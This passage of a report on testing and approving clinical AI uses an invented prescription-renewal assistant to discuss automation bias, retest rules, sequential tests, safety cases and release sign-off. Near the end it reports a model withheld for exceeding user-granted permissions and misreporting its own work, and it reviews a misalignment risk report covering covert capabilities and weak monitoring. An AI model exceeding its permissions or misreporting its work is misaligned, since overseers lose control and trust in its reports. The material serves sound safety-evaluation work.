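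Suppose the renewal assistant's developer had measured the prescriber's 80% catch rate without a recommendation on the screen, and a wrong recommendation lowered it by 11 points. Of the 100 unsafe renewals a year that get past the guardrail, 31 would then reach patients instead of 20. The rate would be about 0.06%, so the assistant would fail. Checking a prescription differs from diagnosing breathing failure, so the true drop could be smaller or larger, but the assistant has little room for one.

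Training in AI doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a course on using AI. They all worked on six written cases and could consult or ignore a language model's advice. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. That group scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the physicians who received sound advice. The study was small, and part of the gap may be due to good advice helping the other group.

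Experience gives clinicians some protection against wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Inexperienced and very experienced readers both chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, accuracy fell to about 20% for inexperienced readers and about 45% for very experienced ones. The renewal assistant's trial should therefore include both trainees and senior prescribers.

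### Measure the prescriber as a layer

To measure the prescriber's catch rate, the developer can plant unsafe renewals in an ordinary list, with a safeguard that stops them from reaching a pharmacy. The planted renewals should resemble the ones the guardrail misses. Some prescribers see the assistant's recommendation and others see the same requests without it. The difference between the two groups' catch rates is the effect of the recommendation. Prescribers should know that the trial includes planted cases, but not which ones they are.

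The assistant stays below its pass mark only if the catch rate is above 75%. If prescribers caught 80 of 100 planted renewals, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 71% to 87%, so the developer couldn't rule out a failing rate. If they caught 240 of 300, the lower end would just reach 75%. Those 300 decisions should come from many prescribers, because one careless person could account for most of the misses.

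Deciding how often to plant them is harder, because people are worse at finding things they seldom see. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. Unsafe renewals that the guardrail hasn't flagged are rarer still, at about one in 470, so prescribers would have to review roughly 140,000 renewals to see 300 such cases. The developer will have to plant them more often than they naturally occur and treat the measured catch rate as an overestimate.

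The trial should also record how long prescribers spend on each renewal and how often they open the patient's record. A prescriber who approves 40 renewals in two minutes isn't reviewing them, even if none was unsafe.

### Designs that help people disagree with the software

Making people form their own view before they see the AI's can reduce over-reliance. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this on people choosing ways to make a meal healthier. Participants who had to decide first, wait, or ask for the advice followed wrong suggestions less often than those who saw a suggestion with an explanation. They also liked these designs less, which matters in a busy practice because staff tend to find ways around steps that annoy them.

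The medical evidence is less clear. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared two orders of work among 70 clinicians. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% on diagnostic cases, those who gave their own opinion first scored 82%, and those with only conventional resources scored 75%. The difference between 85% and 82% could be due to chance. The researchers also didn't plant errors in the AI's advice, so the study can't show which order protects better against a bad recommendation. A fair compromise for the renewal assistant would be to hide its recommendation only for high-risk drugs such as blood thinners, and to test whether that raises the catch rate.

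Penda's experience suggests that how a clinic introduces a tool matters as much as the tool's interface. AI Consult also ran in the background for clinicians who couldn't see it, so the researchers could count the visits in both groups that ended with an unresolved red warning. At first the share was about 35–40% in both groups. It fell to about 20% among clinicians with AI Consult after Penda's staff coached them, tracked their responses to warnings and encouraged them to act on the warnings. This comparison over time can't separate the effect of the coaching from that of growing familiarity with the tool, and a visit that ends without a red warning isn't necessarily safe. But a clinic that only installed the software might have concluded that it didn't work.

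A developer can also change what the reviewer sees. For example, the system could show a note that the record contains no hospital letters from the past three months, although the patient says she was in hospital. A confident paragraph on why naproxen is suitable would give the prescriber little to check. The note also seems better than the X-ray highlights in Jabbour's study, because the prescriber can act on it, but the developer would have to show in a trial that it works.

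Planted cases can continue after the trial as practice. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people find rare ones afterwards. That evidence comes from laboratory image searches, and prescribers may resent being tested during a busy clinic.

Reviewers' skills can also change as they get used to the software. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked at four Polish centres that had started using AI to spot growths in the bowel. In procedures done without the AI, doctors found growths called adenomas in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, so a change in patients or workload might explain some of the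 fall. Still, the renewal assistant's developer should measure prescribers again after six months or a year, including on a day when the assistant is switched off.

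## Decide when to stop revising

The renewal assistant's developer can fix the failures found in testing, test again, and repeat this indefinitely. *An Acceptance Criteria Framework for Determining the Implementation Fit* warns that chatbot development can have no clear end point unless the team has a benchmark for readiness. Without one, a team may stop when the money runs out or when a test happens to go well.

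### Four ways out of the loop

In each round, testers run the assistant on a set of development cases, which the team may study. The team looks for the cause of each failure, such as a guardrail that ignores kidney results more than six months old. The team then changes the instructions, rules, retrieval or review screen and runs the cases again. Before the first round, the developer should write down the conditions for stopping.

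| Ending | Invented rule for the renewal assistant |
|---|---|
| Pass | About 8,190 new test renewals with no unsafe one getting past every layer, within three attempts |
| Abandon | Two revisions in a row fail to cut the misses on the development cases by at least a fifth |
| Halt | A single unsafe renewal that could have killed someone stops the work until the team has explained it |
| Narrow the use | Most of the remaining failures involve a group of drugs or patients that a fixed rule can recognise |

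Suppose the development cases include 400 unsafe proposals. To pass, the assistant can have at most 10 misses, meaning unsafe proposals that get past both the guardrail and the prescriber. Over five versions, misses fall from 60 to 36, 26, 24 and 23. The last two revisions removed only three misses, which could be chance, and the total is still 13 over the limit. The developer should abandon this design, though not necessarily the product. A version in which clinicians' rules decide each renewal might still work, but it would be a new project and need its own tests.

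A halt differs from an ordinary failed test because the team can't end it by reaching a certain score. If the assistant renews naproxen for a patient whose record lists warfarin, the fixed rule that should have blocked the renewal is broken, and earlier results that relied on the rule are in doubt. The team should resume only when it can reproduce the failure, explain it and show that the fix works on variants of the failure it hasn't seen.

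Narrowing the system's use is often the most sensible way to end revision, but it is easy to do badly. Imagine a chatbot that gives problematic answers 8% of the time on every topic. If testers ask it ten questions on each of ten topics, about four topics will have no problematic answers, just by luck. If a developer then released the chatbot for only those four topics, it would still give problematic answers 8% of the time, so the narrower use needs a new test.

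### Why retaking the test weakens it

Under the rule "at most 5 flagged answers in 100", a chatbot with a true rate of 8% passes a single test 18% of the time. If the team makes changes that don't help and tries again with 100 new questions, the chatbot has another 18% chance. The chance of at least one pass in k attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.18)^k

which is 63% for five attempts.

| True rate of flagged answers | Passes one attempt | Passes at least once in three | Passes at least once in five |
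|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 62% | 94% | 99% |
| 8% | 18% | 45% | 63% |
| 10% | 6% | 16% | 26% |

The calculation pessimistically assumes that the revisions achieve nothing, but the developer can't tell from the pass alone whether they helped. A chatbot with a true rate of 2% fails this test less than 2% of the time, so one that failed four times and then passed without any real change almost certainly has a true rate above 2%. Anyone who sees only the final score of, say, 4 in 100 will conclude the opposite.

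Reusing the same questions makes the problem worse. Suppose experts flag eight of the chatbot's 100 answers, and the team adds an instruction to correct each one. The chatbot now gets a perfect score on those questions, but its error rate on new ones may still be close to 8%. This is overfitting, where a system improves on the test cases but not on similar ones.

Overfitting can happen even if nobody reads the questions. If a team builds ten versions that each have a true flagged-answer rate of 8% and runs them on the same 100 questions, the best version will typically have about four flagged answers. The team would pick that version and believe it had found an improvement.

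### Rules for retaking the test

Teams need to retest because a failed test often leads to a real fix. The following procedure limits how much retesting can help a bad system pass.

1. Someone outside the development team collects the final test set and keeps it sealed. After an attempt, the team learns the number of failures but doesn't see the cases, unless one of them is dangerous enough to require a halt.
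2. The developer fixes the number of attempts before the first one. Renaming the product or changing the foundation model doesn't reset the count without the agreement of someone outside the team.
3. Every attempt uses fresh cases, drawn in the same way as before. Failures the team has seen go into a regression set, a collection of old failures that the team reruns after each change to check that they haven't come back.
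4. Later attempts have stricter limits.
5. The developer logs every attempt, including any that the team cut short, with the date, the version, the changes since the last attempt and the result. The log goes to whoever decides on release.

The Utah framework also calls for new questions after a failure, but it allows a mixture of new and old ones when the fault affects only one or two topics. In that case, only the new questions should count towards the pass mark, because the team has already had a chance to fix the answers to the old ones. The framework sets no limit on restarts, so a team with a poor chatbot would probably pass eventually if it kept trying.

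*Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI* (Nemteanu, Mancebo and colleagues, 2026) supports using a regression set. The framework, which is for small companies building medical AI, recommends re-evaluating a model against all the earlier measures after any change, however minor it seems. It hasn't yet been tried on a real product. It leaves the decision to reopen the review to the product owner and the technical lead, in consultation with the team. An automatic trigger would be safer, because these people have the most to lose from a delay.

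The developer might make the limit stricter with each attempt, allowing the chatbot five flagged answers in 100 on the first, three on the second and two on the third. A chatbot with a true flagged rate of 8% would then have a 22% chance of passing at least once, down from 45%. But a chatbot that the team has improved to a true rate of 2% would pass the second attempt 86% of the time instead of 98%.

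The renewal assistant's pass mark of 0.05% requires larger tests. With 5,990 clean cases required per attempt, an assistant exactly at the pass mark would have a 5% chance of passing each attempt and a 14% chance of passing at least one of three. To keep the overall chance at 5%, the developer can divide it equally among the three attempts, which raises the requirement to about 8,190 clean cases each time. Three such tests would use up about six months of the practices' requests, so the developer has a good reason to save an attempt for a version that has already done well on the development cases.

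### Stopping a test early

A developer may not need to finish a test whose result is already clear. But checking results as they arrive and stopping when they look good is another way of retaking the test. In a clinical trial of a treatment that does nothing, researchers who check five times at the usual 5% significance level have about a 14% chance of wrongly finding an effect. Sequential tests account for repeated checks by setting the limits for stopping in advance.

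The statistician Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test during the Second World War for inspecting military supplies. The tester chooses a good error rate and a bad one, then keeps a score of how much better the bad rate fits the results than the good one. The score starts at zero and is updated after each case. For a chatbot, the tester might set the good rate at 2% and the bad rate at 8%, and allow a 5% chance of rejecting a system with the good rate and a 5% chance of accepting one with the bad rate.

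each flagged answer adds ln(0.08 ÷ 0.02) = 1.39

each acceptable answer subtracts ln(0.98 ÷ 0.92) = 0.063

The chatbot fails if the score reaches ln(0.95 ÷ 0.05) = 2.94 and passes if it reaches −2.94. Otherwise the test continues.

| Flagged answers so far | Passes at answer number | Fails if the latest flag came by answer number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47 | – |
| 1 | 70 | – |
| 2 | 93 | – |
| 3 | 116 | 22 |
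| 4 | 139 | 45 |
| 5 | 162 | 68 |

A test of fixed size with the same two error rates would need 129 answers. The sequential test needs about 80 on average for a chatbot at 2% and about 60 for one at 8%. It takes longest for a chatbot at around 4%, averaging about 120 answers and sometimes running much longer. The developer should set a maximum length and count an undecided test as a failure, which can't make it easier for a bad chatbot to pass. The tester also has to shuffle the questions, or a run of easy ones at the start could end the test too soon.

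For the renewal assistant, the developer could take 0.01% as the good rate and the pass mark of 0.05% as the bad one. The assistant would pass after about 7,360 renewals with no unsafe one, and each unsafe renewal would add about 4,000 to the number required. It would fail if two of the first 690 or so renewals were unsafe. This sequential test is longer than the fixed test of 5,990 clean cases, but a good assistant, with a true rate of 0.01%, would pass it about 95% of the time, compared with 55% for the fixed test.

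Clinical trials seldom update their conclusions after every patient, because collecting and checking the data takes time. Many instead use an error-spending rule, which Gordon Lan and David DeMets introduced in 1983. The researchers start with a total allowance for error, such as 5%, and decide how much of it to use at each interim analysis. Most trials use very little of it early, so only an overwhelming result ends the trial at the first analysis.

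The chatbot can be tested the same way, with two looks at the results. It passes after 60 answers if the experts have flagged none. Otherwise the test continues to 131 answers, and the chatbot passes if they have flagged at most five in total. A chatbot with an 8% flag rate would pass at the first look 0.7% of the time and at either look 4.8% of the time, which is within the allowance. A chatbot with a 2% flag rate would finish early about 30% of the time. Allowing the test to stop at 60 makes its maximum length only two answers longer than the fixed test of 129.

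Trials also stop for futility, when a good result has become unlikely. If experts have flagged four of a chatbot's first 60 answers, it can pass only if they flag at most one of the remaining 71. Its chance of passing is about 58% if the true flag rate is 2%, but only 5% if that rate is the 6.7% seen so far. The developer might agree in advance to stop if the chance of passing at the observed rate falls below 10%. Teams tend to override futility rules, so it is safer to set the pass limits as if the rule didn't exist. The chance of passing a bad system then stays the same even if the team carries on.

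An independent committee usually monitors the results of a large clinical trial, and it may stop the trial for signs of harm that would be too weak to prove a benefit, because patients could be hurt while it waits for certainty. When real prescribers are trying out the renewal assistant, one dangerous renewal reaching a pharmacy should be enough to pause the trial, regardless of the overall statistics.

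### Has the search for new failures run dry?

A pass mark limits how often the assistant is allowed to fail, but the developer also needs to know whether testers have found most of the ways it can fail. A week without new kinds of failure is weak evidence that they have, since the testers may have been tired or repeated earlier tests.

The Good–Turing estimate gives a rough answer. According to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025), the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953, reporting on work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, where they needed to estimate the probabilities of items in coded messages. The idea is that a sample with many items seen only once probably comes from a source with many more items still unseen. For failures, the formula is

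chance that the next failure is of a new type ≈ types seen exactly once ÷ total failures seen

The estimate is the number of failure types seen only once divided by the total number of failures, not by the number of types. Suppose the developer runs 3,000 randomly chosen requests through the invented assistant and finds 60 unsafe proposals. Pharmacists sort them into 14 types, six of which occurred once. The estimate is 6 ÷ 60, or 10%. Dividing by 14 would give 43%, which is the share of known types that occurred once and doesn't directly measure the unknown ones.

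If the system makes 1,000 unsafe proposals a year, an estimate of 10% means that about 100 will be of a type nobody has seen or written a rule for, so the search should continue. If the next 3,000 requests bring the total to 120 unsafe proposals, with two types seen only once, the estimate falls to 1.7%, or about 17 a year. The developer could then reasonably end the general search and have the testers focus on the most dangerous drugs.

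The estimate assumes that the failures are independent draws from the same source and that this source resembles ordinary use. Red teaming violates both assumptions. A tester who finds a weakness will try five variations on it, so one type of failure gets five entries and fewer types appear only once, which makes the estimate too low. *Building Probabilistic Models for Natural Language* tested the formula on a million words of text and attributes the formula's errors to similar clustering among words. The developer can count each line of attack only once, but the result still describes what this red team would find next, and patients may use the system differently.

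The pharmacists also have to define the types of failure before they start counting. If they treat every dangerous pair of drugs as a separate type, many types will occur only once and the search will seem far from finished, whereas if they treat all drug interactions as one type, the search will seem complete. The count has to start again after each major revision of the assistant, because the revision can create new kinds of failure.

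Small samples are another problem. *A Natural Law of Succession* leaves the Good–Turing estimate out of its main comparison because it does badly on them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a mathematical guarantee for the size of the error, which holds whatever the mix of types:

error ≤ 1/N + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ) ÷ N)

with a probability of at least 1 − γ, where N is the number of observations. For 95% confidence and 60 failures, the guarantee is 67 percentage points either way, which is useless. Even with 10,000 failures it is about five points. The error will usually be much smaller than this worst case, but the developer should treat 1.7% as "probably low" rather than as a measurement.

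A second team, working separately, can help estimate how many types of failure have yet to be found. If one team finds 20 types, the other finds 15, and 12 are on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 ÷ 12 = 25. The teams have found 23 between them, so about two remain. This estimate is probably too low, because types that are hard for one team to find are often hard for the other.

Neither method accounts for severity. A type of failure that makes up 1% of the total may be the one that kills someone. The developer could therefore also require testers to keep searching until they have gone through a set number of requests, such as 3,000, without finding a new type of failure that could cause serious injury.

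### The cost of another revision

While the developer revises the assistant, patients get current care. Suppose the assistant would let through 40 unsafe renewals a year if the practices started using it today, and three more months of work would halve that. If an audit shows that prescribers working alone let through 100 a year, the delay would result in 15 more unsafe renewals than releasing the assistant today. If prescribers let through only 10 a year, releasing it today would add seven or eight over those three months.

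This calculation treats the 40 as known. If testing has shown only that the figure is below 120, releasing the assistant early might cause five extra unsafe renewals in those three months instead of preventing 15. More testing may then be more useful than another revision, because it could show whether the delay is hurting patients.

The assistant in this example also fails its pass mark, which allows 25 a year. The practices may decide the pass mark was too strict, given how many errors prescribers already make. They can change it, but they should do so openly, give the reason in writing and test the assistant on fresh cases against the new pass mark. A developer can nearly always argue that delay harms patients, and usually earns nothing from the product until its release, so someone without a stake in the product should check the argument.

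Delay does less harm when patients or users already have a reasonable alternative. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, a general-purpose model it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. Users already had GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released earlier in September. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) reports that the new model fell short in staying within the scope and permissions users gave it, and in how it reported on its own work. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) adds that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which the company had to balance against unauthorised behaviour.

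The decision shows that a company can refuse to release a model after internal tests, even with a date planned and competitors close behind. It is less clear whether OpenAI followed a stopping rule. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", but the published statements don't specify the threshold, when OpenAI set it or how many versions the company had tried. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it.

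## Make the case for release and decide who signs it

When the team stops revising the renewal assistant, it has a hazard log, test results and a record of every attempt. Someone still has to write the safety case, which explains why this evidence shows that the assistant is safe enough to use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) stresses that a safety case has to argue that the risk is acceptable, not just list what the developer tested. Britain requires safety cases in defence, nuclear power and rail, according to *Enhancing Covid-19 Decision-Making by Creating an Assurance Case for Simulation Models* (2020), and the NHS standards DCB0129 and DCB0160 require them for health IT.

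*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) divides a safety case into claims, evidence, arguments that link the two, and defeaters, which are conditions that would undermine the evidence if true. For example, the developer might claim that the assistant will never renew naproxen for someone on warfarin. The evidence is a test of the fixed rule with every brand name and code for the two drugs. The argument is that the rule checks every proposal and nothing can override it. One defeater is that the hospital's letter about the warfarin may be missing from the record, which would leave the rule with nothing to match. The developer therefore has to narrow the claim to say that the assistant won't renew naproxen for anyone whose record lists warfarin.

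The Health Foundation, quoted in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, argues that writing a safety case exposes hidden assumptions and makes the reasoning easier to challenge. But *Safety cases for frontier AI* also reports criticism that safety cases give false assurance, because they are very hard to write and review well. The developer chooses the evidence and wants approval, so reviewers should spend much of their time on the defeaters, the possible reasons the argument is wrong.

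Safety cases also go out of date. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025) points out that conventional clinical-safety methods assume stable, repeatable logic, which language models lack. The case should therefore name the versions of the model, instructions and rules that it covers. *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* explains that even an unchanged AI system can become unsuitable as a patient's condition changes. For these reasons, developers keep a safety case up to date until they retire the system, as *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes.

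### A short safety case for the renewal assistant

The main claim is that, in the participating practices, at most 0.05% of the assistant's proposals are unsafe and reach a patient, and that prescribers working alone do no better. All the evidence below is invented.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Why it supports the claim | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2% of proposals are unsafe | 115 of 5,800 proposals in a six-week silent trial | The requests were live and came from the same practices | The mix of patients or drugs changes |
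| The guardrail catches 90% of unsafe proposals | 900 of 1,000 in a held-out test | The developers had not seen the cases | A new model makes errors that are harder to spot |
| Prescribers catch 80% of those the guardrail misses | 240 of 300 planted renewals | They used the real screen, with the assistant's recommendation showing | Prescribers are less careful outside a trial |
| The layers work together | 8,190 new renewals at the first attempt, none of them unsafe and past every layer | The test covered the complete product | The graders can't see a danger that is missing from the record |
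| Prescribers alone let through more | 10 unsafe renewals in an audit of 5,000 | The same graders applied the same definition | The practices have improved since the audit |

The first three results together give the same 0.04% as before, just under the pass mark.

### Attacking the weakest step

The claim about prescribers has the least room for error, because the assistant fails if they catch fewer than 75%. They probably caught more in the trial than they would in practice, because they knew some cases were planted.

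The test of the complete product doesn't settle the question, because the prescribers knew about that test too. Its result is also suspiciously good, since an assistant with a true failure rate of 0.04% would get through 8,190 renewals without a failure only about 4% of the time. The developer may have been lucky, or the assistant may be safer than the separate results suggest. But the prescribers may also have been unusually careful that month, or the graders may have missed some unsafe renewals.

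The graders could easily have overlooked some unsafe renewals, because they read the same records as everyone else. The pass mark allows 25 unsafe renewals a year, and the estimate is 20. If missing hospital letters led to six more that neither the prescribers nor the graders could detect, the main claim would be false.

Reviewers of a real product have missed problems in a similar way. Dora is an automated system that telephones patients after cataract surgery. In the NHS version, described in *Multilingual Voice AI for Postoperative Cataract Follow-Up in Turkish Speaking Patients*, Dora asks scripted questions about symptoms, fixed rules produce a pass or fail, and a clinician reviews the result. *Optimizing the Postcataract Patient Journey Using AI-Driven Teleconsultation* tested a Dutch version. In four patients, face-to-face examinations four weeks after surgery found clinical problems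 that both Dora and the clinician reviewing the calls had missed. A more careful reviewer probably wouldn't have helped, because the calls were about symptoms and these patients had none.

The renewal assistant's developer could respond by collecting new evidence, such as pharmacy and hospital records for several hundred patients whose renewals the graders had passed. It could also narrow the claim to practices that receive hospital letters electronically. Adding more test cases with the same incomplete records would not help.

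### A published argument for a sepsis system

Researchers at the University of York and Imperial College London have published part of a safety argument for the AI Clinician, a program that recommends treatment for sepsis in intensive care. The program, which is not a language model, learned from past patients' records how much fluid and vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure) to give. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) defines four hazardous decisions and uses the records to count how often doctors had made them.

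| Patient's condition | Hazardous decision | How often doctors made it in that situation |
|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 53.7% |
| High blood pressure | The maximum dose of vasopressor | 2.5% |
| Low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid | No fluid | 53.8% |
| Normal blood pressure and signs of too much fluid | The maximum dose of fluid | 37.4% |

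The AI Clinician recommended three of these four decisions less often than doctors made them, and the difference for the fourth, giving no fluid, could have been due to chance. The researchers then retrained it with a penalty for each hazardous decision. Doctors had made such decisions at about 2.2% of the points in the records, and the retrained system recommended them at 1.9%, a relative reduction of 12%.

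Anyone can check this argument and easily find its weaknesses, because its hazards, comparator and thresholds are explicit. If doctors made a "hazardous" decision more than half the time when blood pressure was low, the definition probably includes some reasonable decisions. Festor and colleagues suggest that doctors may have tolerated low pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well. The 1.9% also comes from the data used to retrain the system, so it may be lower than the rate for new patients. And a penalty only discourages hazardous recommendations, whereas a fixed rule could send every one to a doctor for review.

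The researchers used AMLAS, a method that links hazards in the whole system to requirements for the AI model, and they call their approach "necessary but not sufficient". *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* argues that AMLAS and similar methods don't fully cover how clinicians and AI work together. A complete safety case for the AI Clinician would also need to show what doctors do when they disagree with a recommended dose. A planned safety case for ambulance services will probably have a similar gap. Under its protocol, *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response*, users' workload and how quickly they act will be measured only in simulation.

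### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, has published more than most companies about how it makes the final decision. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve acceptance criteria. Some measure driving, such as how the predicted collision rate per million miles compares with that of human drivers, or how well the car avoids crashes that other people's mistakes would cause. One limits needless stops and strandings, much as the renewal assistant's pass mark limits false alarms. Others check the company's work, such as whether staff have finished the hazard analysis and resolved serious bugs on time.

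Waymo sets a target for each criterion before the review, but doesn't combine the results into a single score. Favarò and colleagues say nobody can yet reduce so many kinds of risk to one number. Instead, senior staff weigh the results together, and no criterion automatically outranks the others. A single event can still stop a release, and Waymo says this has happened.

Each method of evaluation has an owner, who reports on how the new version did. A steering committee of senior leaders reads the reports and drafts a recommendation. A Safety Board, which also approved the targets beforehand, makes the decision. It can exclude conditions such as dense fog from its approval, limit the miles the fleet may drive, divide those miles among cities and require a gradual rollout.

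A separate team, led by certified safety experts who didn't develop or run the evaluations, writes the safety case. Another internal reviewer then checks it for bias. These checks are sensible, but a company that wants to expand still makes the final decision.

Weighing the criteria together lets the board notice that several mediocre results add up to a serious problem. It also lets a board that is keen to release excuse one bad result because the other eleven are good. Waymo doesn't publish its targets in these guidelines, so outsiders can't tell how often this happens. The renewal assistant's developer could also weigh its criteria together but keep a few conditions that nobody can waive, including the 0.05% pass mark and the rule that one potentially fatal error halts the release.

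### When the verdict is sounder than the argument

A reviewer can agree that a system is safe and still reject most of the reasons given for it. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, argued in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning that they act against their developers' intentions. The report bases this conclusion on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities" (roughly, the skill to do harm without anyone noticing), that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that Anthropic's precautions would probably prevent most kinds of catastrophic harm.

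Three researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to the safeguards and the training meant to align the models. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

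The reason a model is judged safe determines how long the verdict will last. If a model is safe because it can't do much harm, the next model may not be. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models grow. If the verdict had rested on good safeguards, it might have held for a somewhat more capable model.

The same could happen with the renewal assistant. A reviewer might agree that it is safe, but only because few patients in the first practices take dangerous drugs. If the developer recorded the agreement without the reason, a practice with many heart patients could adopt the assistant, relying on a guardrail that the reviewer never trusted.

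METR's other reviews of Anthropic's reports also judge the conclusion separately from the argument. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier report on the risks of AI automating research and development did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk was low and found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

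For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they couldn't check the evidence behind it. For the November review, Anthropic also shared extensive non-public data.

### Who decides what

Several people have to judge the renewal assistant, and none of them can judge all of it. The work could be divided as follows.

| Who | Main job | Power to stop it |
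|---|---|---|
| Developer | Writes the safety case and reports every test attempt | Can withhold the product |
| Independent evaluator | Attacks the argument and checks the raw results | Can publish an objection |
| Clinical safety officer | Judges whether the remaining clinical risks are acceptable | Can refuse to sign |
| Hospital or practice AI committee | Decides whether the evidence applies to its own patients and staff | Can refuse or suspend local use |
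| Frontline clinicians | Test whether it fits their work, then judge each proposal | Can reject a proposal and ask for a pause |
| Patients | Help decide which harms and delays are tolerable, and report problems | Can ask for a human decision |

In England, clinical safety officers provide a formal check at both the manufacturer and the organisation buying the system. The manufacturer has one under DCB0129. *Regulating the drafting fiction*, an analysis of official guidance on AI scribes (software that drafts consultation notes), reports that NHS England tells organisations adopting these tools to assign one too. They must also complete the DCB0160 documents, confirm that the supplier has met DCB0129 and set up monitoring. The officer can question the clinical reasoning and the safety argument, but needs enough time and authority to say no.

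Joyce and colleagues recommend that hospitals separate the people who want to deploy a tool from those who review it. The deployment team includes someone who knows the clinical work and someone who knows the software. It submits local test results, a plan for managing risks, and a plan for caring for patients if the tool goes offline. A governance team, preferably one that shares no members with the deployment team, reviews these and reports to the hospital's AI committee. At Bryan Health, groups covering clinical care, IT and security, law, quality and data each have their own 12-question assessment. This makes each group less likely to assume that another has checked the security, but the five groups can still miss how the risks combine.

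Patients can help most before release, when the practices decide how many injuries are tolerable and how long a safe renewal may be delayed. After release, patients are often the first to notice harm, as Joyce and colleagues point out, but they may not know that AI was involved, so the practices should tell them. The practices should also make it easy to report an error that hurt nobody. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI treat unsafe recommendations, worsening performance and near misses as patient safety events in their guidance.

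### What clinicians can judge

A prescriber can tell whether a proposed renewal is dangerous for a particular patient if the record is complete. Prescribers are also well placed to notice that the intended use leaves out many of their patients, or that nobody has time to review 60 proposals in a morning. They can judge which errors matter most. The American Medical Association's *AI Tool Evaluation Guide* (2025) gives the example of emergency triage, where doctors may accept more false alarms to avoid missing critical cases.

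Clinicians can't judge a low error rate from experience. Suppose a prescriber handles 1,000 of the assistant's proposals a year. One unsafe renewal would get through every two years at the pass mark, and one a year at twice the pass mark. The prescriber probably wouldn't notice the difference, especially as only one in 100 of these renewals causes serious injury. A year of use without a problem is therefore almost no evidence that the assistant meets the pass mark. Clinicians also can't tell from a few good answers how the assistant performs for patients with kidney failure or for people writing in a second language.

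Doctors need data to answer those questions, and a guide from the American Medical Association lists several warning signs in what vendors provide. A vendor may say that a tool is "validated" without explaining how, or claim that it has no notable biases without giving results for different groups. The evidence may come only from old records, or the description may not say which patients or settings to exclude. The guide also advises doctors to find out who is responsible for acting on the tool's output. A doctor can ask about all of this without understanding the model, but a practice with three doctors may not have time to check the answers. An independent evaluator could check them once on behalf of all practices.

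### Conflicts of interest and liability

The developer earns money from release, the hospital may save money, and the clinician who championed the tool may have staked their reputation on it. These people know the product best, so they should be involved, but none of them should give final approval. Nobody who signs should receive a bonus for launching on time.

Outside evaluators can have conflicts too. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority that the company can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. Its reviews are critical enough to suggest that these ties haven't silenced it. The objection about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic neither vetoed nor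 redacted the October review, but it could have vetoed publication, and readers would never see a vetoed review. An evaluator's contract should guarantee its right to publish a verdict, even if the company can remove trade secrets or patients' details.

Independence doesn't help much if the company's claims are too vague to test. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies don't yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders could cleanly verify or refute. The renewal assistant's developer can avoid this problem by making claims that an evaluator can test, such as "prescribers catch 80% of the unsafe renewals that the guardrail misses".

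Liability can also distort the decision. *Regulating the drafting fiction* cites a report from south-west England that summarises the national position on AI scribes. Under that position, if a tool doesn't comply with the rules, the organisation or individual using it is liable. Professional guidance also holds the clinician responsible for the final record. This gives clinicians a reason to check the software's work, but they can't check test results that the vendor keeps private. If the vendor carries little of the liability, it has less reason to make expensive fixes.

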